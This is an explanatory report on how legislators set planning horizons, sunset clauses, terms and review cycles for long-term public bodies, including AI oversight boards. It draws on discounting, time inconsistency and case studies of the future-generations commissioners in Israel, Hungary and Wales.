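# Choosing planning horizons for AI governance institutions

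## Planning horizons, review dates and terms of office

Governments have begun to set up public bodies to oversee artificial intelligence (AI), and those drafting the founding laws must decide how far ahead each body should look and how long it should last. Legislators have faced the same choice with other public bodies for decades. Someone had to choose the last year of a budget office's projections, the year until which a dike must hold, and the date after which a nuclear waste site no longer has to meet a radiation limit. The subject alone rarely determines these dates. People choose them with an election a few years away and with forecasts that get less accurate the further ahead they reach, and they often don't notice that they are setting several dates at once.

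### Five dates and one invented agency

Calling an institution "long-term" can mean at least five different things. Suppose that a legislature creates an AI Safety Board and writes these dates into its law:

| Date | Meaning | The invented board |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon | How many years ahead a body looks when it projects, plans or judges a decision | 50 years |
| Mandate length | How long a body or rule lasts before it ends or legislators must renew it | 12 years |
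| Term of office | The fixed period for which the head or members serve | 6 years |
| Review interval | The time between one scheduled revision of a plan, rule or projection and the next | 2 years |
| Response time | How long the government has to answer the body's advice | 60 days |

The planning horizon is about 300 times the response time, and there is nothing odd about that. The board's projections run 38 years past its own expiry date. A chair who takes office at the start will approve three revisions and leave long before anyone can check the figure for year 50.

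The 60 days matter only if the law also includes a duty to respond, which requires the government to answer the board's advice publicly but not to follow it. Legislators can also add a trigger, a measured event or value that starts a review or a duty regardless of the date. For example, the board might have to reopen its rules whenever an AI system passes a certain test, which would be useful because AI capabilities can change within months.

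The 12-year limit is a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law or body on a set date unless legislators renew it. It means that the board's supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas otherwise its opponents would need a majority to abolish it. This is useful if the original law rested on bad forecasts, but it is a poor choice if the board is meant to outlast a hostile government. A scheduled review is milder because the board continues to exist while people debate its rules.

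### Elections, budgets and broken promises

The effects of decisions last much longer than the period decision-makers tend to consider. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) attributes this short-termism to political terms of three to five years and to unstable governments. *Governing for the End of the Month* (Chalali, 2026) adds tight budgets and crisis management, and borrows the central banker Mark Carney's phrase "tragedy of the horizon" for long-term risks that fall outside every institution's mandate. A flood barrier shows why governments neglect the long term. Today's minister has to find the money in this year's budget, but another minister will open the barrier, and the floods it prevents will not appear in anyone's accounts.

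Even without elections, governments would have trouble keeping long-term commitments. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government with fixed and agreed goals, which knows exactly what its policies will do, can still end up with a worse result by choosing the best action at each moment. This problem is called time inconsistency. A promise that is best today becomes harder to keep later, and everyone can see that in advance.

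One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. With invented numbers, suppose houses there are worth 20 to the people who would build them, a flood would do 100 of damage, and levees cost 70. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, nobody would build houses, and society would neither gain nor lose. But once the houses are there, spending 70 to prevent 100 of damage is clearly right. Builders know this, so they build, the government pays for levees, and society ends up 50 worse off.

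The government in this example weighs the whole future correctly at every step, and Kydland and Prescott stress that the failure is "not due to myopia". In their two-period model, the condition for the best second-period policy includes a term for how expectations of that policy affected what people did in the first period. A government that decides afresh in the second period drops this term because the first period is over.

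Patents raise the same problem, because once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it. So do tax cuts for investment, which a government can withdraw after the factories are built. Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that are hard to change. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2004), such rules leave little room to respond to unexpected events, so later research turned to institutions, and New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area handed monetary policy to independent central banks with price-stability objectives fixed in advance.

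An AI regulator could face a version of this problem. If it announces a safety standard and a company then spends billions on a system that narrowly misses it, waiving the standard looks sensible. But a company that expects the waiver will put less effort into meeting the standard. Long mandates and fixed terms of office make the waiver harder to grant, but they also make it harder to correct a mistaken standard.

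### How short-sighted voters and politicians are

The evidence falls well short of supporting the common view that voters are impatient and politicians obey them. *The Conditionality of Political Short-Termism* (Ogami, 2024) reviewed 57 empirical and experimental studies and found conflicting results on the most popular claim, that politicians avoid long-term policies as an election nears. Democracies pass fewer climate laws in election years. But election years had no significant effect on carbon dioxide emissions in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and members of the US House of Representatives were more likely to vote for environmental measures shortly before an election.

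A politician's risk of losing seems to matter more than how soon the vote comes. Several studies that Ogami covers link safe seats to higher fuel taxes, pension reform and stronger climate policy. Swedish local politicians saw less conflict between long-term investment and winning votes when they thought a later government was unlikely to reverse the policy. Governments that are reducing their deficits cut infrastructure and research but largely spare education and childcare, which bring benefits sooner.

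In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) used three annual surveys to ask more than 1,500 Canadian local politicians how they would deal with a hypothetical failing bridge. They could choose emergency repairs that would last 10 years, or a new bridge that would last at least 60 but take five years to build and disrupt traffic throughout. A majority chose the new bridge in each survey. When the researchers rewrote the question to stress detours and angry residents, support fell by about 12 percentage points. Politicians who believed that voters think about the long term were 16 points more likely to choose the new bridge than those who believed the opposite. The time left until the next election made no detectable difference. However, the hypothetical choice carried no electoral risk, and Canadian local politicians usually win re-election,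 so the result may not apply to a national government that expects to lose.

Afonso, Alves and Leal (2026), in *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, used quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 and found that government spending, excluding debt interest, rises around regular elections but not around early ones, presumably because governments had no time to prepare. Public investment also rises, sometimes before the election year begins, so a budget cycle is poor evidence that politicians dislike long-lived projects. The meta-analysis *Political Budget Cycles*, which pools over 1,700 regressions from 58 studies, supports the view that leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election, though much less than scholars have tended to report.

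Voters prefer benefits sooner. In *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, Barnfield (2024) had 2,405 people in Britain choose between pairs of hypothetical life-saving policies. Respondents aged 55 and over were 19 percentage points less likely to pick a policy that paid off in 50 years than one that paid off within 10, and 32 points less likely if the wait was 100 years. But these older respondents showed no special aversion to benefits that would arrive after their own deaths, and respondents of all ages cared more about how many lives a policy would save than about when it would save them.

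Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future*, concluded from an experiment on US pension reform that people discount delayed benefits largely because they are uncertain about the long term. Ogami notes that the policy's complexity and distrust of government mattered more in that experiment than any preference for immediate benefits. Greater trust may not extend support to the most distant benefits, however. In a Finnish experiment that Ogami also covers, support held up for benefits 5 to 10 years away but dropped for those 20 to 30 years away, whatever people thought of parliament.

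People may also underestimate how much others care about future generations. In a survey the Miami Herald published, Americans said that government should take into account people living about 17 generations ahead, roughly 425 years, and guessed that their fellow citizens would say about 13. Respondents give up nothing by answering this way, so the 425-year figure deserves little weight. The gap is more interesting because the Canadian politicians' choices closely tracked their beliefs about voters.

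All this strengthens the argument for designing public bodies that can convince people a policy will still be in force when its benefits are due, which is probably worth a lot. The common argument for distance from elections looks weaker, since distance is not obviously worth much by itself.

### What a distant loss is worth today

Even a body with a 50-year planning horizon may give year 50 almost no weight. Economists compare costs and benefits at different dates by discounting, which converts each future sum into its present value:

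present value = value / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the yearly discount rate and t the number of years. Take a loss of 1 billion in 50 years:

| Discount rate | (1 + r)^50 | Present value of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.64 | 608 million |
| 3 percent | 4.38 | 228 million |
| 7 percent | 29.46 | 34 million |

At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a government should be willing to spend up to 608 million now to prevent a loss of 1 billion in 50 years, but at 7 percent it should spend only about 34 million. A high discount rate can therefore cancel the effect of a long planning horizon, yet the choice of rate draws far less public attention.

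HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets Britain's current discount rate at 3.5 percent after inflation. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* gives the formula as r = δ + L + μg. Pure impatience (δ) contributes 0.5 percentage points and an allowance for catastrophe (L) another 1. The remaining 2 points come from assuming that consumption per person will grow by 2 percent a year (g) and that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much (μ = 1). Most of the rate therefore depends on a forecast that our descendants will be better off than we are. For a disaster that would leave them poorer than we are, that part of the rate should be negative.

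The British rate is also lower for more distant years. HM Treasury uses 3.0 percent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 percent after that, and since 2018 it has cut off the calculation at 125 years. One argument for a falling rate is that the right rate is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, the expected present value of the billion is the average of 608 million and 34 million, or 321 million. That corresponds to a rate of about 2.3 percent, well below the 4 percent midpoint, and the gap widens over longer periods.

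American practice shows how easily discount rates can change. The Office of Management and Budget, which tells federal agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, had them use 3 and 7 percent from 2003. Its 2023 guidance, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell describes it, replaced both with 2 percent, with lower rates for distant effects, and promised an update every three years. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. The 2023 guidance had lasted 15 months and had not reached its first scheduled review. Under it, a loss of 1 billion in 50 years counted as 372 million; the same loss now counts as 228 million at 3 percent or 34 million at 7 percent.

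### Forecast error

Uncertainty about the future is a reason to limit a planning horizon, separate from discounting. A body that sets its discount rate at zero counts a loss in 2076 as much as one today, but it still doesn't know what will happen in 2076.

If forecasters expect an economy to grow by 2 percent a year and it actually grows by 1 or 3 percent, their projection will be off by about 5 percent after five years. After 50 years, the economy will be 39 percent smaller or 63 percent larger than they projected. Random yearly shocks partly cancel out, so the error they cause grows roughly with the square root of time, but the error from a mistaken trend compounds. This example is also a mild case because it assumes that only the growth rate is wrong, whereas a new technology or a war can make the whole model useless.

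Long-term policies also face political uncertainty. Sheffer and colleagues point out that outside conditions may change unpredictably, that results depend on future office-holders with other priorities, and that the effects may be hard to observe when they arrive.

Raising the discount rate is usually the wrong way to account for forecast uncertainty, because uncertainty can make a future loss larger as well as smaller, while a higher rate always reduces its present value. It is better to use ranges instead of single figures, along with short review intervals and triggers. Forecast error does not always justify a short planning horizon, since an agency that buries waste or builds a sea wall affects the distant future whether or not it can predict it. But forecast error does rule out a detailed plan for year 50 that nobody may reopen before year 20.

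Choosing dates for a public body is difficult mostly because a government wants people to believe its promises but also expects to get some things wrong. Making promises hard to change guards against time inconsistency, the temptation to abandon them later, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct.

### Durability and effectiveness

A body is durable if it survives a change of government, or a conflict with one, with its powers and budget intact. It is effective if its existence changes decisions. A council that publishes a report every year for 30 years is durable, but it is not effective if ministers never read the reports. A commissioner who stops a harmful project in the second year has been effective, even if they lose the office in the fourth.

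Durability is much easier to measure than effectiveness, since anyone can look up whether an office still exists and what its budget is. Measuring effectiveness requires a comparison with what the government would have done without the office, and few researchers have attempted one. Ogami's review concludes that little is known about how well bodies for future generations reduce short-termism. *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* (Tasaki and Kameyama, 2024) summarises a comparative study by the political scientist Michael Rose, who found that such bodies can usually speak up for future people but often lack the means to act as real watchdogs, and that governments can ignore them. Averchenkova and colleagues likewise find that most of these bodies have no binding powers and work through advocacy, reports and meetings.

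Influence could plausibly make an institution less likely to last, because a body that changes decisions makes enemies, and some of them will end up in government. But durability may also increase influence, if officials take advice more seriously from an office they expect to outlast them.

The first cases below come from outside AI and cover commissioners for future generations, budget offices, infrastructure planners and a nuclear waste standard. The rest cover two groups of AI oversight bodies, one in the European Union and the other in the United States and Britain.

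## Israel and Hungary: strong commissioners for future generations who lost their offices

Most public bodies that represent future people can only advise, but Israel and Hungary gave theirs more power. In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a commissioner who could delay bills, and in 2008 Hungary's parliament elected one who could take polluters to court. Although neither office had a sunset clause, the Israeli commissioner served a single five-year term and was not replaced, and the Hungarian commissioner had a separate office for less than four years.

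The usual explanation is that both were too strong. That is at least part of the story in Israel, but it fits Hungary badly.

### Twelve fields and no number of years

The Israeli commissioner's powers came from the Knesset's *חוק הכנסת (תיקון מס' 14), התשס"א-2001* (2001), an amendment to the statute that governs the parliament's proceedings. It defined a matter of "particular interest to future generations" as any matter with a considerable effect on them in one of twelve fields: the environment, natural resources, science, development, education, health, the economy, demography, planning and building, quality of life, technology and law. The list did not include defence or foreign affairs, though the parliament's Constitution, Law and Justice Committee could add other fields.

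The amendment set no planning horizon. The closest thing to one is in the Knesset's *Commission For Future Generations*, a booklet in which the commission described its work and reprinted the law with explanatory notes. The notes mention how hard it is to assess a law's effects over "the next generation or two", which would be roughly 25 to 60 years. The booklet also describes how Finland's parliament requires regular government reports on the country's future over 5 to 15 years, so the commission knew that a legislature could set a horizon in years.

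Without a fixed number of years, the commissioner had to judge case by case whether a bill reached far enough into the future. This gave him a great deal of freedom, because a budget, a pension law and a coastal building plan could all qualify. But members of parliament who resented his involvement also had no agreed test for showing that a bill was outside his remit.

### How time to prepare became a power to delay

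On paper the commissioner could only give opinions. The procedure ran as follows:

1. The Knesset's secretariat sent him every bill, and its committees sent him all regulations awaiting their approval, except confidential ones.
2. He chose the bills that mattered to future generations and told the Speaker, who told the chairs of the committees concerned.
3. Each chair had to invite him to the debate and agree its timing with him, allowing reasonable time to collect data and write an opinion.
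4. A summary of his opinion went to the full parliament along with the bill.

The third step gave him leverage. According to the Knesset booklet, his opinions had to be detailed, academic and supported by comparative research, so they took time to prepare. He could also demand documents from ministries, local authorities, state companies and any other body that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, inspects. A minister could refuse if disclosure might endanger security, foreign relations or public safety. Otherwise the ministry had to answer, and the commissioner had a defensible reason to ask for more time while he waited.

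The commissioner had no legal right to stop anything. In the Hebrew text of the Knesset amendment, the committee chair decides how long a "reasonable time" is (the booklet's English translation says only "at his discretion", which a reader could easily take to mean the commissioner's). The commissioner's request for time was powerful because of legal deadlines. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) explains that he claimed the right to give an informed opinion even when the law obliged the Knesset to decide by a certain date. This amounted to an informal veto.

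Suppose a committee has 14 days left before such a deadline and the commissioner asks for 30. The chair can refuse, and members will then vote on a bill that parliament's own guardian of future generations has publicly said he had no time to study. Or the chair can ask which changes would satisfy him. The commission's flow chart of the legislative process allowed for the second option. Once changes had been agreed with the commissioner, a bill could go to its final readings and he did not have to submit an opinion, so he could offer to forgo one in exchange for amendments.

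The power to delay works best against urgent bills, because a government with six months to spare loses little by waiting one month. It is also useless against neglect. If a minister never proposes a flood barrier, there is no bill to delay, and much of what people complain about as short-termism is neglect of this kind.

Shlomo Shoham, a judge, was the only person to serve as Israel's commissioner for future generations. He had earlier been legal adviser to the Constitution, Law and Justice Committee and knew how committees worked. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) quotes his view that a commissioner who delays bills "risks drawing antagonism from all sides". Shoham added that the power to delay bills was rarely used, and then behind the scenes.

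That discretion makes it hard to tie the power to a particular bill. The commission's best-documented work includes a bill to regulate development along the Mediterranean coast and a mandatory pension law, for which Shoham sat on the steering committee. The pension law responded to pension fund deficits that wrong forecasts had helped to cause, so it suited a body concerned with the long term. But the commission did not claim that a delay had changed either one. The claim that it had an informal veto also comes from Shoham, since Krajnyák's account relies on a chapter that Shoham co-wrote. The mechanism is plausible, and the members' later complaints suggest that they felt its effect, but how often it changed a law is unknown.

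### Ending an office by doing nothing

The Speaker could dismiss a commissioner only for misconduct, permanent incapacity or a serious criminal conviction, and only after holding a hearing and then getting the agreement of the committee that runs the Knesset's internal affairs. Getting rid of the office was much easier, because the law required the Speaker to appoint a successor, between 90 and 30 days before the end of the term, only "if at all possible". The law provided for a stand-in from the commission's staff while the post was vacant, but the Speaker chose the stand-in too.

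Shoham's term ended in 2006 and no new commissioner followed. According to Krajnyák, parliament abolished the commission in 2007. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development takes its explanation from a 2013 study by the Knesset's research centre, which pointed to the commission's cost and to members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that the commission had failed to separate supplying facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad". That complaint is not really about delay, since a member could also make it about an office that could only publish reports.

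The complaint about cost may stem partly from how the law funded the office. The commission had its own line in the Knesset's budget, so members could see exactly how much of parliament's money went to an office that criticized their bills.

The office also lost its supporters in parliament. All six sponsors of the original bill belonged to Shinui, a small secular party led by Yosef Lapid. Shinui lost every seat in the March 2006 election, just as the office came up for renewal. The sponsors were no longer there to lobby the Speaker to fill the post, and future generations could not do so themselves. Losing this support probably mattered at least as much as the commissioner's powers.

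### A Hungarian commissioner with a lawyer's tools

Hungary's office followed a longer campaign. Debisso and Szabó (2021), in *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*, trace it to 2000, when the environmental group Védegylet (Protect the Future) put forward a bill drafted by László Sólyom, the first president of Hungary's Constitutional Court. The political parties were indifferent, so Védegylet and other groups set up a shadow ombudsman, which took up cases and published annual reports under the bill's rules as though parliament had passed it. Two attempts to submit the bill failed before parliament approved the office almost unanimously in 2007. Sólyom, by then president of the country, nominated Sándor Fülöp, whom parliament elected by a two-thirds majority in May 2008 for a six-year term.

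Fülöp's title referred to future generations, but his remit was mostly environmental. As Krajnyák points out, the constitution of the time did not mention future generations, and the commissioner's legal duty was to protect the right to a healthy environment. The law set no time horizon in years, but his duties included considering the quality of life of future generations when he assessed local governments' long-term plans.

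Fülöp's powers went well beyond those of an ordinary ombudsman, who investigates public authorities and recommends remedies. He could tell a person or company to stop illegally damaging the environment. If that failed, he could ask a court to ban the activity, order preventive measures and make the polluter restore the site. He could also challenge laws before the Constitutional Court on his own initiative.

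He seldom used his powers against polluters. Krajnyák explains that using them too closely resembled the work of the environmental authorities, and that taking over part of that work would have made the ombudsman less independent of the government. The research project CONVERGE also describes an office that did more investigation and advocacy than litigation. The office had about 40 staff and tracked its performance by counting complaints handled, legal proceedings started, events held and research projects commissioned. Counts of complaints and events are weak evidence of effectiveness. CONVERGE credits the office with many investigations, including work against the privatisation of public water utilities, but judges that it had limited influence on legislation.

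Fülöp's most lasting influence was probably on the new constitution, the Fundamental Law of 2011. He asked its drafters to include the precautionary principle, the polluter-pays principle, and a ban on weakening existing environmental protection. They included none of these in the form he wanted. He also asked them to mention future generations, and they did so several times. Article P makes natural resources, including farmland, forests, water reserves and native species, the common heritage of the nation, and obliges the state and everyone else to preserve them for future generations. Krajnyák calls Fülöp's proposal to mention future generations "undoubtedly successful", which may overstate his influence, since the drafters could have had their own reasons. Hungarian courts have relied on Article P ever since.

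### The merger of 2012

The same constitution abolished Fülöp's office. From 1 January 2012 a single Commissioner for Fundamental Rights replaced the separate commissioners for civil rights, national minorities and future generations, and Fülöp became one of two deputies.

| | Commissioner, 2008–2011 | Deputy, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | President of Hungary | Commissioner for Fundamental Rights |
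| Who elects | Parliament, for six years | Parliament, for six years |
| Staff | About 40 | 4 at first |
| Investigations | Opened them independently | Proposes them to the Commissioner and takes part |
| Polluters | Could tell them to stop, then go to court | No such power |
| Constitutional Court | Could challenge laws directly | Can only propose that the Commissioner do so |

As the first row shows, the official whom the deputy will work under, and may need to disagree with, now proposes the candidate. This change is easy to overlook because Parliament still has to elect the deputy by a two-thirds majority.

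The official notes to the constitution did not explain why such a large change was necessary. Legal scholars whom Krajnyák cites argued that a growing number of ombudsmen would interpret rights differently and come into conflict. Fülöp replied that environmental cases need experts in transport, energy, planning and several branches of law, and that such work would suffer inside a hierarchy. He challenged the merger before the Constitutional Court. By the time the court dealt with the case in June 2012, control of it had passed to his legal successor, the new Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, whose office had benefited from the merger. The new commissioner did not wish to continue the case, and the court rejected the motion.

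Fülöp resigned on 29 August 2012 and left office three days later, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's notice *Deputy Commissioner leaves Office*. *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a history by the merged office (AJBH), says he resigned because of the changes. He had served a little over four years of his six-year term.

### What a deputy can do

Parliament elected Marcel Szabó to the post in October 2012, and he left for the Constitutional Court in 2016. Debisso and Szabó argue that the merged structure has advantages, citing the town of Ózd. In the summer of 2013, the municipality shut down public standpipes because some poor families had not paid their bills. The Commissioner and the deputy issued a joint report arguing that everyone has a right to a minimum quantity of drinking water, whatever they can afford. Water supply concerns both people alive now and people not yet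 born, so a joint office suits it. However, Szabó was defending a job he had held, and an independent commissioner could also have signed a joint report.

The court record is better evidence. In 2017 the Constitutional Court drew on a brief from the Commissioner and the deputy when it ruled that the state could not sell protected nature areas without legal guarantees that they would be preserved.

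A year later, a dispute arose over a law passed by Parliament that would have let people drill and use groundwater wells without limit. The deputy, by then the environmental lawyer Gyula Bándi, wrote a brief against it. Hungary's president used his arguments in a petition to the Constitutional Court, and many organisations, including the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, supported the challenge. The court found the law unconstitutional, reasoning that groundwater belongs to the state and to the nation's common heritage, and that unlimited drilling would weaken existing protection. The court thus applied a ban on weakening protection, even though Fülöp had failed to get that ban into the constitution's text.

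Bándi could not have brought that case alone, and so many others opposed the law that it might have been struck down without him. But the president's petition and then the judgment drew on the brief, which is about the strongest evidence available that an adviser changed a decision. The court broadened Article P further in 2025, when it struck down part of Hungary's climate act and held that the article also protects the climate. Bándi stressed this point in AJBH's *A jövő nemzedékek szószólójának közleménye az Alkotmánybíróság klímatörvénnyel kapcsolatos 5/2025. (VI. 30.)*.

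The deputy's independence is harder to judge. Krajnyák reports that the deputies have gained powers, staff and media attention since 2012, and Debisso and Szabó describe the future generations deputy as free to act alone on environmental matters. But M.A. (2026) reports in *Az alapvető jogok biztosa tavaly még eltávolította a kirekesztésre figyelmeztető dokumentumokat* that the other deputy's published warnings were removed from the ombudsman office's website in November 2025. The warnings concerned segregation in church schools and a law that lets municipalities protect their "local identity". In June 2026, after a change of government, the Commissioner published a report that raised essentially the same problem with that law. A deputy whose warnings can be removed from the office's own website is not very independent, whatever powers the statute grants.

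### The government of 2026

Péter Magyar's Tisza party took power in 2026 with a two-thirds majority, after 16 years of rule by Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, and has changed a good deal of the constitution. Gizińska, in *Magyar’s first 100 days in office*, lists an early end to the president's term, shorter terms for Constitutional Court judges and new limits on how long anyone can be prime minister. She lists no change to the ombudsman or the deputies among these reforms. The government also plans an entirely new constitution, which reopens the question of the deputy's post because the present constitution created it. Parliament re-elected Bándi for six years in December 2022, as AJBH's *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations* records, so the current term should run until late 2028.

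In *Fenntartható Magyarország* (MTA, 2026), a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences recommends restoring independent powers to the representative of future generations, either in a separate office or within the present one. Bándi sits on the committee.

So far the government has focused on enforcement. Ancsy (2026), in *Kormányszóvivő*, reports that the cabinet has approved a national environmental authority, due to start work on 1 January 2027, with a "green guard" of at least 50 people to act against illegal dumping, forest damage and unlicensed wells. Some of its work would overlap with the powers Fülöp had against polluters. But it will be part of the government, so it cannot replace a watchdog that parliament elects to oversee the government.

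### Were they too strong?

In Hungary, the commissioner for future generations was one of many institutions that Fidesz weakened as it remade the state. Less powerful bodies fared no better, which suggests that the commissioner's powers did not bring the office down. The commissioner for national minorities had no special power to sue polluters, yet became a deputy on the same day as Fülöp. Gizińska notes that Orbán's government cut short the term of András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, in 2011. Fidesz had already restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review laws on public finances. The Fiscal Council, which assessed the state budget, also lost its staff in this period.

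A change of majority made this possible, though the new majority probably had not always disliked the office. A nearly unanimous vote in 2007 must have included Fidesz, then the main opposition party. But in 2010 one party gained enough seats to rewrite the constitution alone, and Sólyom, the office's most important patron, left the presidency.

Fülöp's powers are a more plausible explanation for how deeply the merger cut his office. Parliament could have put three ombudsmen in one building and left the environmental one with 40 staff and the right to go to court, but somebody decided against that. Perhaps ministers or companies found these powers threatening, or perhaps officials thought they duplicated the work of environmental authorities, as Krajnyák suggests. Cost is a weak explanation, because about 36 posts would take up a tiny share of a national budget.

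In Israel, members of parliament did object to the commissioner's authority, so the usual explanation is partly right. But they also complained about money and moralising, and the office had lost its sponsors. The office only ever had one head, whose influence came partly from years of work inside the committees, so nobody knows whether the power to delay would have mattered much under someone else. A weaker commissioner might well have lost the office in 2006 too. Hungary's office depended less on one person, and the deputy's post has survived two changes of holder.

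The two cases show that the rules for replacing a commissioner matter as much as the rules for dismissing one. If Israel's law had kept Shoham in office until the Knesset appointed a successor, opponents would have had to vote openly to abolish the office, and some of them might not have bothered. No such clause would have saved Fülöp, because the party that wanted the merger could change any clause. Two cases cannot show how much power such an office can safely have. The Welsh commissioner, who cannot compel anyone, and Michael Rose's comparison of eight such bodies are better tests of that question.

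## Wales: a commissioner who advises but cannot compel

Wales's commissioner for future generations cannot delay a bill or take a polluter to court. The office opened in 2016, now has its second commissioner, and has lasted longer than the Israeli and Hungarian offices combined. Labour, the party that created it, lost power for the first time in May 2026, and the office still exists. It is much harder to tell whether the office has changed what Welsh public bodies decide.

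### How many years is the long term?

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. It sets seven goals, including a healthier, a more equal and a globally responsible Wales, but it does not define the long term in years.

In the statutory guidance *Shared Purpose* (2016), Welsh ministers expected public bodies to look "at least 10 years ahead" and added that "best practice would be to look 25 years ahead", which they took to be about a generation. They said the right period depends on the decision, and that the habit of setting priorities only three to five years ahead may have been a weakness of past practice. Public bodies must take the guidance into account but do not have to follow it.

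The goals also have a target date. In *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing for new ministers, Derek Walker, Future Generations Commissioner for Wales since 2023, treats them as a description of Wales in 2050. His *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) has a foreword in the voice of an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050.

Wales's fixed date of 2050 gets closer every year, unlike a planning horizon that moves forward annually. It was 34 years away in 2016 and is now 24 years away, slightly closer than best practice. By 2040 it will be at the 10-year minimum. A fixed date lets people check in 2050 whether Wales met its goals, whereas a body that always looks 25 years ahead can keep moving the date. But someone has to replace a fixed date before it gets too close, and Walker has already called for a national conversation about Wales in 2100.

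The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, told the Welsh parliament (the Senedd) that some public bodies' objectives cover more than a decade and others five years or less, partly because of political cycles. Its evidence appears in *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's review of the Act's first ten years. A council with five-year objectives may have set them with 2050 in mind, but outsiders can't easily tell. Walker told the committee that this variation makes it impossible to assess progress, and wants the government to impose a common framework on each sector.

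### Objectives, reviews and audits

The Act mostly works by making public bodies state their aims and explain themselves. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, counts 55 bodies with this duty, including the Welsh ministers, councils and health boards. Each must set objectives that contribute as much as possible to all seven goals, take all reasonable steps to meet them, state when it expects to do so, and report every year. Thirteen public services boards, which bring together councils, health boards, fire services and the environment agency, also assess local well-being and write a plan every five years. The Vale of Glamorgan council complained that the assessment and planning take up nearly half of each cycle.

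Ministers appoint the commissioner for a seven-year term after consulting a Senedd committee. Sophie Howe served from 2016 to 2023. Most of the work is advice, training and research, and the office is tiny. The economist Calvin Jones told the Senedd committee that the office has £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or about £1 for every £19,000.

The commissioner's strongest power comes from section 20 of the Act, *Reviews by the Commissioner*. A review runs as follows:

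1. The commissioner chooses one or more public bodies, which can include ministers, and investigates how well they take account of the long-term effects of what they do.
2. The bodies must supply the information the commissioner asks for, unless another law forbids it.
3. The commissioner makes recommendations.
4. Each body must take all reasonable steps to follow them, unless it "is satisfied that there is good reason" not to or decides on an alternative.

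The last step comes from section 22 of the Act. It goes further than an ordinary duty to respond, because a minister who simply dislikes a recommendation still has to find a reason for rejecting it. However, the body under review decides whether its own reason is good enough. Walker told the committee that the power was weak but the strongest one available.

The Auditor General for Wales examines how public bodies set their objectives and plan to meet them, which overlaps with the commissioner's job of monitoring the same objectives. The two offices have settled the overlap in a memorandum of understanding, but the current Auditor General, Adrian Crompton, told the committee that nobody designing the duties from scratch would arrange them this way. The present duty mostly covers how bodies set objectives, and Crompton would like to examine more broadly how they are carrying out the Act.

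### A timetable built around elections

Most of the important documents have deadlines that depend on an election:

| Document | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Government's well-being objectives | Ministers | Within 6 months after a Senedd election |
| Future Trends Report | Ministers | Within 12 months after a Senedd election |
| Future Generations Report | Commissioner | About a year before the next Senedd election |
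| Report on examinations | Auditor General | About a year before the next Senedd election |
| Local well-being plans | Public services boards | Within a year after local elections |

Publishing the two watchdogs' reports a year before an election gives parties time to use them in their manifestos. The order of the first two documents makes less sense, because the objectives are due six months before the report on future trends, so ministers can set them without it. According to Minnis, this happened the first time, when the government published its objectives in November 2016 and its first trends report in 2017.

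The Senedd has moved from five-year to four-year terms, which shortens the whole reporting cycle. Commissioners published their main reports in 2020 and 2025, and the next is due in 2029. Over 20 years, the office will write five of these reports instead of four. The commissioner must also take account of the latest trends report, and will have about two years to do so instead of three. The public services boards stay on a five-year cycle, so local and national documents will no longer follow the same schedule. Walker's term ends in 2030, the year of the next Senedd election, so a new commissioner and a new government may both start at about the same time.

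A shorter review interval could be useful if conditions changed quickly. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible for the Act until the 2026 election, thought a shorter interval might add urgency. But Denbighshire council told the Senedd committee that local well-being changes so little in five years that its assessments are likely to be repetitive. More frequent reports will also leave a small office with less time for other work.

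The committee recommended that the government identify by June 2027 which deadlines in different laws it could align. A narrow bill would then give ministers temporary or specific powers to change those dates. This would be convenient, but ministers could also use the powers to postpone a critical report until after an election. Parliament could prevent this by letting ministers move only their own deadlines.

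### Slow and mixed results

From May to December 2025, the committee received 59 written submissions, questioned witnesses on five days and heard from nearly 350 citizens. Its members, who came from four parties, concluded that public bodies had put the Act into practice too slowly and with mixed results, and that the rhetoric had often exceeded any change people could see where they live.

Few of the citizens had heard of the Act, although they liked its aims once somebody explained them. Many felt that public bodies held consultations and then ignored the answers. Prevention was the part of the Act that worried the committee most, and health bodies and others complained that yearly budgets push out spending on it. Walker had asked the government to ring-fence money for prevention. Ministers refused, arguing that public bodies should manage their own budgets and that prevention is hard to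 separate from their other work.

The Auditor General's 2025 report also found that the Act was influencing longer-term planning and some daily decisions, but was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended". Walker said much the same that year in the BBC News article *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*.

All this is testimony, much of it from organisations that the Act binds or that campaign on its subjects. Several witnesses, including Howe, pointed out that it is hard to show that any decision resulted from the Act. The Auditor General has not assessed the Act's value for money and thinks that doing so might be impossible.

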